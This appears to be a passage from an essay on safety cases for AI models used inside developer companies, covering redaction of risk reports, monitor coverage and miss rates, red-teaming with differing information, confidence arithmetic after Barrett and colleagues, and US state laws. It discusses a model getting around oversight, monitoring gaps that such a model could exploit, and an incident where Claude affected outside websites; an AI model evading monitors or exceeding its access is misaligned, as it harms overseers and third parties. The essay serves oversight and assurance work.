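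Anthropic redacts its risk reports for public safety, commercial and legal reasons, so a reader can't assume that a missing passage would be dangerous to publish. It discloses that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. For its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also made the text it had removed available to its technical employees, including an internal Stress-Testing Team, and promised it to some outside reviewers. It asked the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In October it withheld the names of the organisations whose websites Claude had affected, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

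A developer can usually publish how well a safeguard works without explaining how it fails. For example, it can report that its monitor missed 13% of attempts and covers 92% of agent use, which gives readers enough to check the arithmetic. It can share the list of missed attempts and details of where the other 8% of use occurs with private reviewers. Once the developer has repaired a weakness and tested the repair, it has less reason to keep the details secret, although other companies may still have the same weakness.

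If the safeguards work only while the model lacks information about some weakness, secrecy is one of the safeguards, and the developer should list it in the claim. A leak would then invalidate the claim. The developer can measure how much the safeguards depend on secrecy by running the red-team test twice, once with testers who have only the information the model could have and once with testers who have all of it. If the testers' success rate is 1% in both tests, the developer can publish more. If it rises from 1% to 30%, the developer needs better safeguards and should keep the details from both the model and the public until it has them.

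### How much confidence the argument deserves

After checking all this, a reviewer still has to decide how likely the argument is to be right. One method for this is Assurance 2.0, developed by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to part of a broad inability argument about cyberattacks, but the method should work for narrow claims too.

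Confidence in this sense is separate from any probability in the claim. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts sun and whose forecasts of sun are right 19 times out of 20, so the confidence in the forecast is 95%. A developer might similarly claim that the chance of a leak is at most 1%, and be 90% confident in its argument. The other 10% is the chance that the argument doesn't support the claim, in which case the chance of a leak might be 2% or 50%.

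A developer can often be more confident in a weaker claim. For example, an argument that the chance of a specified loss is below 2% may be much easier to believe than an argument that the model poses no risk at all.

To work out the confidence in a whole argument, the reviewer estimates the confidence *c* in each part and combines the estimates. Barrett and colleagues try two methods:

- Product: overall confidence = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ
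- Sum of doubts: overall confidence = 1 − [(1 − *c*₁) + (1 − *c*₂) + … + (1 − *c*ₙ)]

Multiplying the confidence in each part gives the correct overall confidence if the parts are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a slightly lower figure, which is a safe lower bound even if the parts aren't independent.

Barrett and colleagues' example has only seven parts, but to reach 95% confidence overall, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, whether they multiplied the confidences (0.993⁷ ≈ 95.2%) or subtracted the total doubt from 1 (1 − 7 × 0.007 = 95.1%). With 95% confidence in each part, the product would be only about 70%. An argument with 50 parts would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

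I doubt that anyone could honestly claim 99.3% confidence that a red team is as inventive as the model it stands in for. Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be very hard to reach, particularly where part of the argument depends on uncertain future events. They add that their result applies to arguments that fail if any part fails. Two independent arguments for the same claim, each deserving 80% confidence, would together give 96%, because both would have to be wrong. Anthropic's August arguments would gain much less from being combined, since many of them depend on the same claim about covert capabilities.

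To produce the estimates, Barrett and colleagues adapt the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts make estimates, consider one another's reasoning and revise. They use language models as the experts so that other people can repeat the process and inspect the reasoning. But the process can produce the same wrong estimate each time. A developer that treats its model as possibly hostile also can't let that model rate its own safeguards, and should be wary of using closely related models.

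Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to produce, but they thought trying could improve a safety case. This is partly because the attempt brings out defeaters, which are specific doubts about the argument. "The monitoring does not cover evaluations" would have been a good defeater for Anthropic to investigate before the summer of 2026. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit job is to find such flaws.

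They also suggest prioritizing defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. Checking that a monitor is running everywhere it should be would come near the top of most lists, because the check takes fairly little work and a failure could invalidate the claim.

Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides for itself when it has done enough.

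### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their rules on internal use of models are nearly identical, according to Delaney and colleagues. A developer must publish its approach to catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review whether its safeguards are adequate when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company, and report on the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

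Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. Developers have to follow the plan they publish, so a company with a vague plan may find it easier to comply than one that names its safeguards precisely.

California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Noticing an incident can take much longer. One of the four incidents that Anthropic described in September had happened in January.

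Illinois goes further on outside checks. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026 and effective at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, by which time a three-month claim made in December 2026 would have come up for renewal four times.
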